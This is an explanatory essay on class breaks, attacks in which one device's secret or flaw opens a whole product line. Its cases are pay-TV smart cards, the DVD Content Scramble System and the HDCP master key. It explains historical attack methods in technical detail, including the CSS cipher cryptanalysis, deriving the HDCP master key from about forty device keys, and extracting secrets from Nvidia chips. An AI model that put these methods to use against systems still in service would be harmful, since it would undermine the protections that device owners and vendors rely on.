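# Class breaks: when one device's secret opens a whole fleet

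## What a class break is

A class break is an attack that works against every device of a kind, not only the one first attacked. Most examples come from computing, because manufacturers make thousands or millions of identical copies of a digital product, and whatever opens one copy may open the rest. Film discs, car remotes, smart lamps, games consoles and industrial controllers have all suffered class breaks, and in each case the weakness was a secret number that worked for many devices. The same problem could now arise for AI chips with built-in rules about who may use them and how, since such rules do little good if opening one chip unlocks all the others.

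*Class Breaks*, a short essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2016) for the website Edge, explains the idea with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with another of the same design. An electronic hotel lock may have a design flaw that lets an attacker make a key card for every door. If the attacker publishes the software, people with no skill can open the doors too. Schneier compared this to a difference insurers know well, in which burglaries and house fires strike a few scattered homes a year, while a flood reaches the whole neighbourhood or nobody. He added that attackers, unlike floods, are not random, because they look for class breaks and adapt to the defences they meet.

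### Shared flaws and shared secrets

The examples in Schneier's essay are all design or programming mistakes, such as a hole in an operating system or a weakness in internet-connected cameras that lets an attacker add them to a network of hijacked machines. Each is a shared flaw, meaning that every copy of the product contains the same mistake, so one method of attack works on all of them.

A class break can also come from a shared secret, a secret value that a manufacturer stores in many devices or that is valid for many devices. The design may contain no mistake that an ordinary test would find, but anyone who extracts the secret from one device then has it for all of them. The two causes often occur together, since an attacker may well need a flaw to reach the secret. But the attacker has to exploit that flaw only once, in their own workshop, and the process can be slow, expensive and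 destructive. Fixing the flaw afterwards gains the manufacturer very little, because the attacker already has the secret.

Giving each device its own secret does not remove flaws that the devices share. The DS5002FP, a 1990s security chip from Dallas Semiconductor used in payment terminals and pay-television equipment, had a different key in every unit. A European signals security agency had described the chip's family as the most secure processors on general sale, but Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, reported that Kuhn had broken it. The chip kept its program encrypted in ordinary external memory and decrypted each instruction as it fetched it. Kuhn built a circuit that inserted guessed bytes into the instruction stream, more than 300 times a second, and watched how the chip reacted. Once he could recognise the effect of a few encrypted instructions, he could assemble a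 short program that made the chip output the contents of its memory. The circuit cost under $100, a test clip cost about $200 more, and the project took less than three months in a student laboratory. Because the keys differed, he would have had to wire up each further chip, but the same equipment and method would have worked on all of them.

### The cryptographic terms

A bank card in a shop's payment terminal is enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

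- A *symmetric key* is one secret number that both sides hold, so the bank can check a code from the card because the bank has the same number as the card.
- A *private key* and a *public key* are a matched pair, of which the card keeps the private one to itself while anybody may have the public one.
- A *signature* is a value that the card computes from a message, such as "pay this shop $20", with its private key, and that the terminal can check with the public key but could not have produced.
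- A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an authority (here the bank), that a given public key belongs to this particular card.
- *Revocation* means making the rest of the system refuse a key or certificate known to be compromised, as when the bank puts a stolen card on a list that every terminal consults.
- *Attestation* is a signed statement by a device about what it is or what software it runs, for instance a message from the terminal to the bank giving its software version.
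- A *side channel* is a physical trace of a calculation, such as the power the card draws or the time it takes, from which an observer can work out the key.

*Extraction* means getting a secret out of a device by any of these routes, or by opening the chip and reading its memory. It was already routine for professionals in the 1990s. Schneier (1998) wrote in *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* that his consulting firm had yet to find a security token whose keys it could not recover through side channels.

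Engineers put shared secrets into products because of how symmetric keys work. With a symmetric key, anyone who can check a code can also forge one. A shop terminal that has to check any customer's card without calling the bank therefore needs a secret that covers all the cards. Anderson and Kuhn noted that most electronic-wallet systems in 1996 stored such universal secrets in retailers' terminals. With key pairs, the terminal needs only public keys, which are of no use to a thief.

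### Four levels at which a secret can sit

The damage from extracting a secret depends on how many devices it covers. In the widest case, one secret covers a whole system and is only as safe as its worst-protected copy. In the conference talk *Security in the Real World*, Schneier (1999) gave the examples of a single secret in all the fare terminals of a subway, in every mobile phone, or in every European satellite television decoder, and warned that recovering from a compromise is very hard.

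A narrower secret can cover a single product model. Manufacturers who encrypt a device's software to stop competitors from copying it often program the same decryption key into the entire family. In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021) give this reuse as the main reason to spend heavily on extracting a key from a single chip.

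A batch key covers a limited group of devices. Early American nuclear warheads with code locks used batch keys, according to an account that Anderson and Kuhn pieced together from open sources. A maintenance engineer replacing a power supply might see the code, so the designers gave each small batch of warheads its own code instead of using one for every weapon. Banks considered something similar for payment cards. *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1997) reported a plan for only 10,000 different private keys per issuing bank, so a bank with a million cards would have had about a hundred cards on each key. Anderson and Kuhn had also shown that a crooked shop terminal could use a brief electrical disturbance to make a card produce a faulty signature, and that one such signature was enough to compute the card's private key. They concluded that criminals might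 soon be able to forge cards for a substantial part of the bank's customers.

At the narrowest level, every device has its own secret, as the Dallas chip did. Even then, there is usually still one secret for the whole system, because an authority has to sign the certificates or the maker derives the individual keys from a master key. That secret can stay in a guarded building instead of going out in every product, but it can still be stolen. Schneier recalled concluding with a colleague that the top signing key of VeriSign, which issued certificates for much of the internet, could be stolen for $50 million, because buying the company would cost about that much.

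### What the attacker pays

A simple model puts numbers on the difference between the levels. Let F be the fixed cost, which the attacker pays once to learn a method or a secret: equipment, months of work, ruined samples. Let c be the per-device cost, which each further device adds. If n devices share one secret, controlling all of them costs about F. If each device has its own key, the attacker has to repeat the extraction every time, and the total is

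F + c·n.

If F = $200,000, c = $5,000 and n = 10,000, a fleet with a shared secret costs the attacker about $0.2 million to break. A fleet with separate keys costs $200,000 + $5,000 × 10,000 = $50.2 million, about 250 times as much. These numbers are illustrative. Batch keys fall in between. If each key covers b devices, the attacker needs n/b extractions, so with b = 100 the same fleet costs $0.7 million.

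Breaking a single device costs almost the same under either design, $200,000 against $205,000, so the value of separate keys lies entirely in the term c·n. That value depends on c staying high, and the record on this is mixed. In *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999) distinguished attacks that open the chip from attacks that leave it intact. Opening a chip and probing its wiring took hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory. A probing workstation cost from tens of thousands to over a hundred thousand dollars, although a patient buyer could assemble the tools second-hand for under ten thousand. An attack through the card's normal contacts, once prepared for a given processor and software version, usually took only seconds to repeat on the next card. Pirates combined the two by opening a few chips to learn how the product worked, then using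 that knowledge to build a quick attack that needed no opening. In terms of the model, they paid a large F to push c towards zero, and when c is near zero separate keys protect very little.

Newer methods move costs in the same direction. Krachenfels and colleagues loaded many known keys into a training device and scanned it with a laser through the back of the chip. They then trained neural networks to tell from the images whether each bit was a 0 or a 1. The networks could read an unknown key from another chip of the same type after one or a few scans, without anyone having worked out the chip's layout. This works because all chips of a family have the same layout, even when their keys differ. Laser equipment for one of their two scanning techniques costs around $100,000. The attacker still has to put each victim chip under the microscope, so at one chip a day, a single laboratory would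 need more than 27 years for 10,000 of them.

The model doesn't account for who pays F. Once one person publishes a shared secret, everyone else gets it free. The model also assumes that the attacker wants many devices. To defeat copy protection, one may be enough, because a film extracted from a single player can be distributed to everyone. Kömmerling and Kuhn listed copyright enforcement among the uses in which opening a handful of cards is enough to break the whole system.

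### Pay television before the DVD

Engineers had seen all of this happen on a commercial scale before anyone broke the protection on DVDs. *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the pay-television systems of the late 1980s and 1990s. The broadcaster scrambled the picture, and a set-top box unscrambled it with keys from a smart card, a plastic card with a small processor. Designers put the costly video circuits in the box, which was meant to last, and the secrets in the cheap card so that the broadcaster could replace the card after a hack.

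Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* describes VideoCrypt, a system in which the broadcaster sent a 32-byte message every two and a half seconds and the subscriber's card computed from it a 60-bit value that the box used to unscramble the picture. All subscribers received the same scrambled picture, so all cards on a channel had to return the same value. The secret calculation therefore had to be in every card, and every subscriber had a copy at home to experiment on.

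Attackers could buy or rent the tools they needed. Anderson and Kuhn exposed a smart-card chip and kept it working, using nitric acid, acetone and other supplies that cost $30 at a pharmacy. Some pirates also used ion-beam machines, which can cut and redraw the wiring on a chip. These machines cost millions of dollars, but semiconductor companies rented out time on them. According to Kömmerling and Kuhn, from about 1994 attackers reverse engineered almost every type of card processor used in European pay television, and later American and Asian ones, and sold the secrets in clone cards. The industry replaced its processors several times. Because a pirate could spread the fixed cost over all his customers, Kuhn concluded that pirates would take any security chip apart within weeks if they saw a million dollars of profit in it. He judged the smart cards of the day "unsuitable for holding global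 secrets".

Some of the piracy did not require extracting a secret from a card. Early cards left the factory with every channel enabled, and the broadcaster switched off the unpaid ones by radio. Subscribers found that a strip of tape over one contact stopped the card from recording the order. The cards shared this flaw, and exploiting it cost almost nothing per card. VideoCrypt cards also all gave the same replies, so the owner of a genuine card would record its answers during a programme and post them on a web page. People without a card could tape the scrambled broadcast and use the answers to unscramble it later on a computer. Giving each card its own key would not have stopped this, because every card would still have produced the same value.

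Kuhn's slides also describe a scheme that keeps working after pirates open some cards. The broadcaster keeps a pool of 300 keys in ten rows of thirty and gives each card one key from each row, so an opened card exposes one key per row. After pirates have opened 20 cards, any particular key is still secret with probability (29/30)²⁰, about 51 per cent. The probability that all ten of an honest subscriber's keys are exposed is therefore about 0.49¹⁰, or 0.08 per cent. Only those subscribers need new cards, because the broadcaster can reach the rest with keys that the pirates do not have.

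In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn stated the general principle that a prudent engineer makes sure that the penetration of a moderate number of devices will not be disastrous for the system. Two years later Schneier proposed a stricter rule, that someone who reverse-engineers a smart card should learn only the secrets in that card and nothing that helps him break other cards in the system. Giving each card its own keys satisfies the first half of this rule, but the second half is much harder to meet, as the Dallas chip had shown, because a method learned on one card helps with the next. In a June 1999 talk, Schneier included DVD players among his examples of global secrets and predicted that the protocols protecting DVDs would be broken within the year.

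## DVD players and the Content Scramble System

Schneier's prediction came true within about three months. *The Truth about the DVD Hack* (Kersey, 1999) reprints an unconfirmed statement that, by the middle of September 1999, two groups of programmers had separately written code that could unscramble DVD films protected by the Content Scramble System (CSS). Film studios had asked for this encryption because anyone can copy a digital disc without loss of quality. An industry body, the DVD Copy Control Association, licensed CSS to any company that paid an annual fee and agreed to keep the keys secret.

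### From the player key to the film

Players of every brand have to be able to read the same disc. CSS therefore encrypts the video once and puts the keys on the disc too, in locked form. Schurmann, Andersen and colleagues (2006), in *The Rise and Fall of DVD Encryption*, a student report from the University of Aarhus, describe the steps that a player goes through:

1. The player uses its *player key*, which the manufacturer built in, to decrypt the *disc key*, which is specific to that DVD.
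2. With the disc key it decrypts a *title key*. A disc has one for each title, such as the film itself and a documentary about its making.
3. It combines the title key with five unencrypted bytes at the start of each 2,048-byte sector of the disc. The result is the *sector key*, which differs from sector to sector.
4. With the sector key it unscrambles the remaining video data in that sector.

All of these keys are 40 bits (five bytes) long. The disc key is stored in a hidden area called the disc key block. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) describes the block as a five-byte hash, which lets a player check that it has the right disc key, followed by 409 copies of the disc key, each encrypted under a different player key. A player with the key for slot 213, for example, decrypts that slot and checks the result against the hash. If the check fails, the player tries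 another of its keys.

Stevenson worked from leaked code and had not seen the official documents. His figure of 409 is slightly too high, because the hash and 409 copies would take up 2,050 bytes, two more than the sector holds. Schurmann and colleagues examined real discs and found only 32 different encrypted copies, each repeated 12 or 13 times in a scattered order. The repeats are easy to spot because the same disc key encrypted under the same player key always gives the same five bytes. The students guessed that the repetition was meant to keep a disc playable if part of the block became unreadable.

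Every DVD player in the world depended on a few dozen keys. Accounts differ on how the industry distributed them. ISE (2005), a security consultancy, wrote that every player of a given model had the same keys. A Norwegian appeal court concluded that each licensed company received either one key or two, but could not tell which, because the association refused to show the material to the prosecution's experts (Borgarting Appellate Court, *The Norwegian DVD case*, 2003). On either account, players of the same model shared a secret that opened every disc on the market.

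### The plan for a leaked key

The disc key block let the studios respond if someone extracted a manufacturer's player key. They could press all future discs without the copies of the disc key that the stolen key unlocked, so it would still open every disc already sold but no new ones. *DVD cracks* (Assange, 1999) forwards a summary of this plan from the newsletter NTK, which pointed out that the manufacturer's players would also be unable to play new films. NTK doubted that the industry would dare do this to its own licensees.

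A disc made without the leaked key's slots would lock out every player that used the key, including the hundreds of thousands that honest customers may have bought. Schurmann and colleagues found that CSS had no provision for replacing a player's key. A software company might have sent out an updated program, but the owner of a hardware player would have needed a new one. If more than 32 companies held licences, some of them must have shared keys, so revoking a key could also have locked out customers of a company that had leaked nothing.

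### Xing, DeCSS and the courts

A program that plays DVDs on an ordinary computer cannot easily hide a secret, because its user can inspect it as it runs. Licensees had to disguise their keys, and by most accounts one of them did not. Patrizio (1999) reported in Wired, in *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch*, that programmers had found an unencrypted key in XingDVD, made by a subsidiary of RealNetworks. The company did not return his calls. In the Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003), the evidence on this point consisted of chat logs and the testimony of Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian who was 15 at the time of the break. All of it came from the people involved, though the court heard nothing to contradict it. The logs show that an anonymous German known as "the nomad" took the Xing player apart. Johansen, whom newspapers credited with the break, got the decryption code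 from the nomad through an intermediary.

Johansen combined that code with another programmer's code for the authentication step, in which a disc drive and a player check each other before the drive releases any keys. He added a simple Windows interface and published the result, DeCSS, on 6 October 1999. It wrote an unencrypted copy of a film to the user's hard disk. He also uploaded the source code by mistake. It contained the Xing key, and he removed it the same day because he feared the association would withdraw the key, which would disable DeCSS. On 25 October somebody anonymously posted the source code to a mailing list for people writing a DVD player for Linux.

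American and Norwegian courts reached opposite results under different laws. In the United States, film studios sued the owners of websites that offered DeCSS. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal court in New York held that posting or linking to the program violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in tools that circumvent access controls. An appeal court upheld the judgment in 2001, according to The IT Law Wiki. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen with gaining unauthorised access to data. The Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, reasoning that people who lawfully buy a film may watch it, even in a way the producer did not intend. The Borgarting court unanimously rejected the prosecution's appeal that December. It added that buyers may make a private copy because discs scratch easily, and that nobody had shown DeCSS had ever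 been used to open an illegally acquired film.

### One player key leads to the others

The plan to drop a leaked key depended on a leak exposing only one key. But every slot on a disc contains the same disc key, encrypted under a different player key, so an attacker with one working player key can find the rest. He decrypts his own slot to get the disc key, then tries every possible player key on another slot and keeps any that produce the disc key. Some wrong keys will fit by chance, so he tests the candidates on another disc.

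A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough for a home computer to try them all. Brian Demsky, who had downloaded the source code while it was online, told Johansen on 7 October that he was testing 2.5 million keys a second on a 450 MHz processor. At that speed a full search takes about five days. He presumably found a faster method or more machines, because on 9 October he sent Johansen about 400 keys. That is close to the number of slots, so he may have been counting repeats. In *CSS key generation analysis*, a contributor to the Linux list who signed as aaron (1999) estimated that a full search would take about 17 hours on a cheaper 366 MHz chip. Patrizio reported that Johansen and his partners had guessed more than 170 working keys before they got bored and stopped.

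Removing the Xing key from new discs would by then only have locked out Xing's customers. To shut out DeCSS, the industry would have had to drop every player key in use, which, as NTK put it, meant turning every hardware player sold so far into scrap.

### Stevenson's attacks

All this still took hours or days of computing. Frank Stevenson, a programmer who later testified in the Norwegian appeal, reduced it to seconds. He read the code posted on 25 October, found three weaknesses within a week, and described them in his paper of 8 November.

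Stevenson blamed the key length on American export rules, which the Borgarting court also described as barring encryption of more than 40 bits. Governments wanted to be able to find such keys by trying every possibility, so CSS would have been weak even with a perfect cipher. But the cipher gave less than 40 bits of protection. It generates a stream of bytes from two shift registers, rows of bits that move along one place at a time while a new bit, calculated from some of the old ones, enters at the end. The first two bytes of the key set the starting position of a 17-bit register, and the remaining three set that of a 25-bit register. Each register also starts with one bit set to 1, so it can never fill up with zeros. The cipher adds the two outputs together byte by byte, carrying any overflow to the next byte.

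An attacker who knows what some encrypted data contained can use six known bytes of the stream to break the cipher. He guesses the starting position of the short register, which has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities. For each guess, he subtracts the short register's output from the known stream to get the long register's output. Four bytes of that output are enough to calculate the long register's position, as Stevenson explained in a version corrected on 13 November. The attacker then runs both registers forward and checks whether they produce the remaining two bytes. Because he searches for only 16 bits of the key and calculates the other 24, this takes about 17 million times less work than trying every key. A variant needs only five known bytes, because the fixed bit in the long register makes up for the missing information.

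**Reversing the mangling step in 2⁸ guesses.** When CSS encrypts a key instead of video, it also passes the key's five bytes twice through a scrambling step, which Stevenson called mangling. The step mixes each byte with its neighbour, a fixed look-up table and one byte of the cipher's stream. An attacker who knows a disc key and one of its encrypted copies can try all 256 values of the last of the five stream bytes. Each guess determines an intermediate value, which gives the fourth stream byte, and the rest follow in turn. The attacker checks the guess against the one remaining equation. Given the five stream bytes, the 2¹⁶ attack yields the player key.

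Together, these two attacks replaced the search through 2⁴⁰ keys that Demsky and others had used to get from one player key to the next. In 2006 Schurmann and colleagues needed about 20 milliseconds per key on an ordinary computer. Stevenson (1999) wrote in *More on CSS*, a message dated 30 October, that a "deluge" of player keys appeared on the Linux list shortly after he published the method.

An attacker can recover the disc key from its hash in 2²⁵, or about 34 million, attempts. The hash, at the start of the disc key block, is the disc key encrypted under itself, so the disc key is both the message and the key. The attacker guesses the first two bytes of the disc key, which also set the short register, and one intermediate byte of the mangling step, which gives 2²⁴ combinations. These determine the first, second and fifth bytes of the stream, apart from one unknown carry bit that doubles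 the work to 2²⁵. Subtracting the short register's output leaves three bytes from the long register. A table prepared in advance gives the starting position that produces them, and this contains the other three bytes of the disc key. The method sometimes returns several candidates, which the attacker tries on the film to find the right one.

The attack requires no player key and took less than 18 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium III. A full search at Demsky's speed would have taken five days on a processor of the same clock rate. After this, even replacing every player key would not have saved CSS, because every disc still had to carry the hash for players to check.

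### Two separate failures

The DVD break exposed two separate flaws, shared keys and a weak cipher, which most accounts run together. Fixing either would have left the other. With a strong cipher, the Xing key would still have opened every disc in the shops, and Schneier (1999) argued in *DVD Encryption Broken* that the scheme would have been flawed even with triple-DES, a much stronger standard cipher. But a strong cipher would have prevented an attacker from using the Xing key to calculate the other player keys. The studios could then have excluded the Xing key from new films, which would have protected those films until another key leaked but hurt Xing's customers.

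Even if each player had used its own keys with the same cipher, an attacker would not have needed to extract any of them. Stevenson notes in the opening lines of his paper that the films would be unprotected even if the hardware kept its keys perfectly secret. An attacker could avoid the per-device cost c by attacking each film directly, which took 18 seconds.

A separate key for each player would not have fitted into the DVD format. If 100 million players each needed their own 16-byte copy of the disc key, the copies would fill 1.6 gigabytes, about a third of a single-layer disc. AACS, the successor to CSS on Blu-ray and HD DVD, gives each player its own keys, so it needs a way of addressing them that takes less space.

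Neither repair would have protected the film after decryption. According to the Borgarting court, a Russian known as "Landy" had already captured a film in April 1999 by tapping the decrypted data from another software player, PowerDVD, while it was playing. Schneier expected every software player to have this weakness, because the computer has to decrypt the film to show it. He noted that the industry wanted to keep the picture encrypted until it reached the monitor and decrypt it there.

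## The HDCP master key

In February 2000 Intel published High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), the kind of scheme Schneier had expected the industry to want. It encrypts video on the digital cable between a source, such as a disc player or computer, and a display, to prevent recording from the cable. It also lets each device check that the other has a licence. HDCP does not protect the film on the disc, which relies on CSS or its successors. The licensing authority is an Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection LLC, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*.

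HDCP avoids the worst mistake of CSS by giving every device its own secret key, so the authority can revoke one device without disabling a manufacturer's whole range. But the authority computes all these keys from a single master key, and the calculation is so simple that anyone who has extracted about forty device keys can work out the master key.

### How two devices agree on a key

Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues (2001), in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, reduced the protocol to a few steps:

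1. The authority gives each device a *public vector*, a row of forty bits of which exactly twenty are ones, and a *private vector*, a list of forty secret 56-bit numbers.
2. When somebody connects a player to a television, the two devices send each other their public vectors.
3. Each device picks the twenty numbers in its own private vector that stand where the other's public vector has a one. It adds them up and keeps the last 56 bits of the total.
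4. Both devices arrive at the same total, which becomes their shared key. To confirm this, the player sends a random number, and the television replies with a 16-bit value computed from that number and the key.
5. The player also checks that the television's public vector is not on the revocation list. The authority can list a device if its private vector has leaked, or if the US National Security Agency asks.

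Any player can therefore work with any television without contacting a server, using little more than addition. The designers told Crosby and colleagues that HDCP had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a chip. Because of that limit, the designers invented their own method instead of using a standard one.

The totals agree because the authority calculates every private vector from the matching public vector with the same secret table of numbers, S. If v is a device's public vector and u its private vector, then

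u = S·v, and the shared key is K = u_A·v_B = u_B·v_A.

Rolf Blom, an engineer at Ericsson, had presented this idea at cryptography conferences in 1982 and 1984. In a network of n users, each user would normally need n − 1 keys to talk privately with all the others. *An Optimal Class of Symmetric Key Generation Systems* (Blom 1985) describes a scheme that instead gives each user k secret numbers from which to calculate any of those keys. If fewer than k users pool their secrets, they learn nothing about anyone else's keys, but k users together can calculate every key in the network. No scheme with this threshold can use less storage. HDCP devices store forty numbers each, so the threshold is about forty. To stay secure after a million devices had been opened, each device would have had to store a million numbers, or 7 megabytes.

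### A worked example

A two-by-two table S is enough to show the attack. Let its rows be (7, 3) and (3, 5), with all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

- Device A has the public vector (1, 2). Its private vector is (7×1 + 3×2, 3×1 + 5×2) = (13, 13).
- Device B has the public vector (2, 1). Its private vector is (7×2 + 3×1, 3×2 + 5×1) = (17, 11).
- When they connect, A computes 13×2 + 13×1 = 39 and B computes 17×1 + 11×2 = 39.

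An attacker who opens only A cannot tell which key B shares with some third device. There are 101 symmetric tables that fit A's numbers, and between them they produce every possible key. But suppose he opens B as well. He writes the unknown table as (p, q) and (r, s) and gets four equations:

- p + 2q = 13 and 2p + q = 17, so p = 7 and q = 3.
- r + 2s = 13 and 2r + s = 11, so r = 3 and s = 5.

This is the authority's master key. The attacker can now invent a device C with the public vector (1, 1) and calculate its private vector, (7 + 3, 3 + 5) = (10, 8). When C connects to A, C computes 10×1 + 8×2 = 26, and A computes 13×1 + 13×1 = 26. A cannot detect that the authority never issued C. The attacker can also eavesdrop on any two devices, because he can calculate their shared key from the public vectors they send each other.

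### Forty devices are enough

The real table has 40 × 40 = 1,600 entries. Each opened device supplies forty equations, so forty devices supply 1,600. The equations must not repeat each other, as they would in the example if B's public vector were (2, 4), exactly twice A's. For HDCP, the forty public vectors have to *span* the set of valid ones, which means that combining them can produce every other valid public vector. Crosby and colleagues generated 10,000 random groups of each size and counted how many contained forty vectors that did:

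| Devices opened | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a spanning set | 0.295 | 0.773 | 0.940 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Devices give their public vectors to anything that connects to them, so an attacker can check whether a group's vectors span the space before he opens any of the devices. Once he has the forty private vectors, an ordinary desktop computer can calculate the master key in a few seconds.

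He could get the private vectors by reverse engineering forty software players, by opening forty devices, or by buying key pairs. The licence agreement offered manufacturers 10,000 pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each, so forty pairs came to $64 worth of keys. Crosby and colleagues concluded that the authority was in effect selling a large part of its master secret to every licensee.

In the earlier cost model, an attacker on HDCP pays F + 40c instead of F + c·n, and devices after the fortieth add no cost. At the same illustrative prices, breaking the whole system costs $400,000, compared with $50.2 million for 10,000 devices with unrelated keys.

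The attack worked however the authority generated its keys, a method the HDCP specification did not disclose. Crosby and colleagues proved that if the two totals always agree, the private vector for a sum of public vectors must be the sum of their private vectors, apart from differences that never affect a shared key. Some table like S must therefore exist, and an attacker can solve for it, so preventing the attack would have required a different kind of protocol.

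Keith Irwin independently discovered the same attack in 2001. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, also found weaknesses that year but withheld them because of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

### Revocation lists and signatures

HDCP's revocation list contains public vectors, each with twenty ones among its forty bits. There are about 138 billion such vectors, so an attacker with the master key can keep choosing unlisted vectors and calculating the private vectors that match them. The attacker can also copy the public vector of an honest customer's television, in which case revoking the attacker's device would also revoke the customer's.

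The authority could have tried to limit the damage by issuing public vectors only from a restricted subset, so that opened devices would not reveal the entire table. Crosby and colleagues described a way around this, which they called parroting. The pirate device waits for the player's public vector, sends it back as its own, and calculates the matching private vector. HDCP doesn't require a player to check whether the vector it receives is its own, and that vector is very unlikely to be on the player's list of revoked devices. Parroting works only if the authority calculates keys for players and displays in the same way, which Crosby and colleagues assumed.

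Signing the public vectors would stop the attacker from inventing new devices, but not from decrypting video or cloning existing devices. The authority would issue a certificate for each vector, and devices would refuse any vector without one. Certificates are public, so the attacker could still read the vectors of two connected devices and use the master key to calculate the key that protects their video. He could also use the master key to calculate a real television's private vector, then put it into a clone along with the television's certificate.

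Crosby and colleagues recommended abandoning HDCP for standard cryptography. They estimated that a secure design would take just under 30,000 gates, three times the designers' limit. An existing public-key circuit would use 18,000, a cipher 3,000 and the rest a generous 9,000.

### The master key appears

The industry kept HDCP and built it into televisions and players. In April 2006 the computer scientist Edward Felten worked through the algebra with four imaginary devices in *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*, a post on Princeton CITP's blog. He called the forty-device version "eminently doable" and thought it was only a matter of time before someone did it.

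On 14 September 2010, news sites reported that somebody had posted a 40-by-40 table of 56-bit numbers on Pastebin, a website for sharing text, with instructions for making device keys from it. Intel confirmed two days later that the table was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Intel had derived device keys from the table and found that they worked with the keys it had issued.

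Despite that headline, Intel did not think anyone had stolen the key. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, said that nobody at the company ever saw the key and that someone had reconstructed it with "mathematics and computers" (Yam, *Intel Threatens to Sue HDCP Crack Users*).

Fourteen years later, at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany in December 2024, two hackers who go by segher and Wanda claimed responsibility for the work. Their slides, *The Master Key* (segher and Wanda, 2024), describe it in detail. Segher found the first key pair in a firmware update, a file that a manufacturer distributes to replace a device's software. More updates brought the total to seven, eight or nine pairs. The group considered Mac laptops as a source of the rest but could not easily extract the keys.

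They turned to Nvidia graphics cards, which Wanda was reverse engineering for Nouveau, a project to write open-source drivers. On the cards she studied, a separate memory chip held the HDCP key in encrypted form. When the card started, a small security processor decrypted the key and passed it to the display circuits. The processor contained 63 secrets of 128 bits each, the same in every Nvidia chip of this type. Each chip also had its own 40-bit number, but Nvidia had not tied the encryption of the HDCP key to the individual card. So although the device keys were different on every card, a shared secret protected all of them.

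The processor did not let ordinary programs read the 63 secrets, but it did let them use the secrets in arithmetic. It also had a privileged mode, which it entered only if a program came with the right check value, a kind of signature. Wanda took a single bit of a secret and used it to alter a check value that she knew to be correct. If the bit was 0, the check value stayed the same and the processor accepted the program, but if it was 1, the check value changed and the processor refused. She could thus work out each secret in 128 attempts.

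A second flaw let the hackers run their own programs in the privileged mode. When the processor rejected a check value, it left the correct one in a register, and the hackers could reuse it from there. Nvidia had fixed these flaws in its next generation of chips before the group looked at any of them, so the method worked only on one low-end graphics chip and two motherboard chipsets.

The group needed many copies of the right card, so a colleague called bushing bought about 45 from an online shop. After reading out the keys, they returned the cards. The shop refunded them at the current price, which had risen since the purchase, so they made a small profit.

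Unlike the worked example, the final algebra did not have a unique solution. Every public vector contains twenty ones, so no combination of them isolates a single entry of the table, and many different tables produce the same device keys and would work equally well. Segher filled the undetermined parts with random numbers, because otherwise Intel might have worked out which key pairs, and therefore which devices, the group had used. WikiLeaks declined to publish the result, and the group posted it on Pastebin.

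The account comes only from the people involved, but it fits the other evidence. Intel had also concluded that somebody had calculated the key. Forty-five cards and about eight keys from firmware make about 53 key pairs, and according to simulations by Crosby and colleagues, 50 random pairs are almost certainly enough to calculate the master key.

### Intel relies on hardware costs and the law

Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* that the leak had destroyed both of HDCP's functions. An eavesdropper could now decrypt the video, and an unlicensed manufacturer could make keys that every device would accept. He expected little to change for consumers, because mainstream manufacturers would keep buying licences. He thought HDCP had been more "a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market" than a security system.

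Intel's public position relied on the same manufacturers. TechPowerUp quoted Waldrop as saying that the technology "will remain effective", and he pointed to the large number of licensed devices in use. He also argued that anyone using the key would have to build it into a chip, which he called difficult and costly. Intel would sue anyone who sold such a device.

The claim about chips held up for about a year. Lomb and Güneysu (2011), in *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware*, put all of HDCP's cryptography onto a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Benno Lomb, a final-year student at Ruhr University Bochum, did the project for his degree thesis. His board sat between a Blu-ray player and a screen. It appeared to the player as a licensed display, decrypted the video and sent it to the screen unprotected. Ruhr-Universität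 Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011) put the material costs at about €200. Tom's Hardware's *Intel HDCP Cracked Using $350 Hardware Kit* gave the board's list price as $349, or $199 for universities.

Güneysu, who supervised the thesis, did not expect pirates to bother with this, because they had easier ways to copy films. Video on the cable is uncompressed. A high-definition film at 24 frames a second produces about 150 megabytes a second, so a two-hour film fills more than a terabyte. The pirate has to compress it again, which makes it much more work than copying the compressed film from the disc. He saw a more serious danger for government agencies and armed forces that used HDCP to keep information on their screens confidential.

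Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American hardware designer, found a use for the master key that involves no copying. bunnie studios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* describes his open-source device, which alters the picture on an HDCP-protected cable without decrypting the film. Huang argued that the device made it harder for a court to treat the master key itself as a circumvention tool.

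Boxes that remove HDCP were on the market well before 2010. An Engadget report, reposted as *HDCP 'master key' supposedly released, unlocks HDTV copy protection permanently*, named two, the HDfury2 and the DVIMAGIC. Making one didn't require the master key. A participant in the forum thread *HDCP Master key just cracked?* (hajj_3, 2010) explained that a manufacturer could take a licensed receiver chip with a valid key and connect its decrypted output to a second chip with HDCP switched off. The authority can revoke the key in such a box, and a commenter on *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) said this happened often. With the master key, a manufacturer can give its boxes a new key whenever the old one is revoked.

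### HDCP 2

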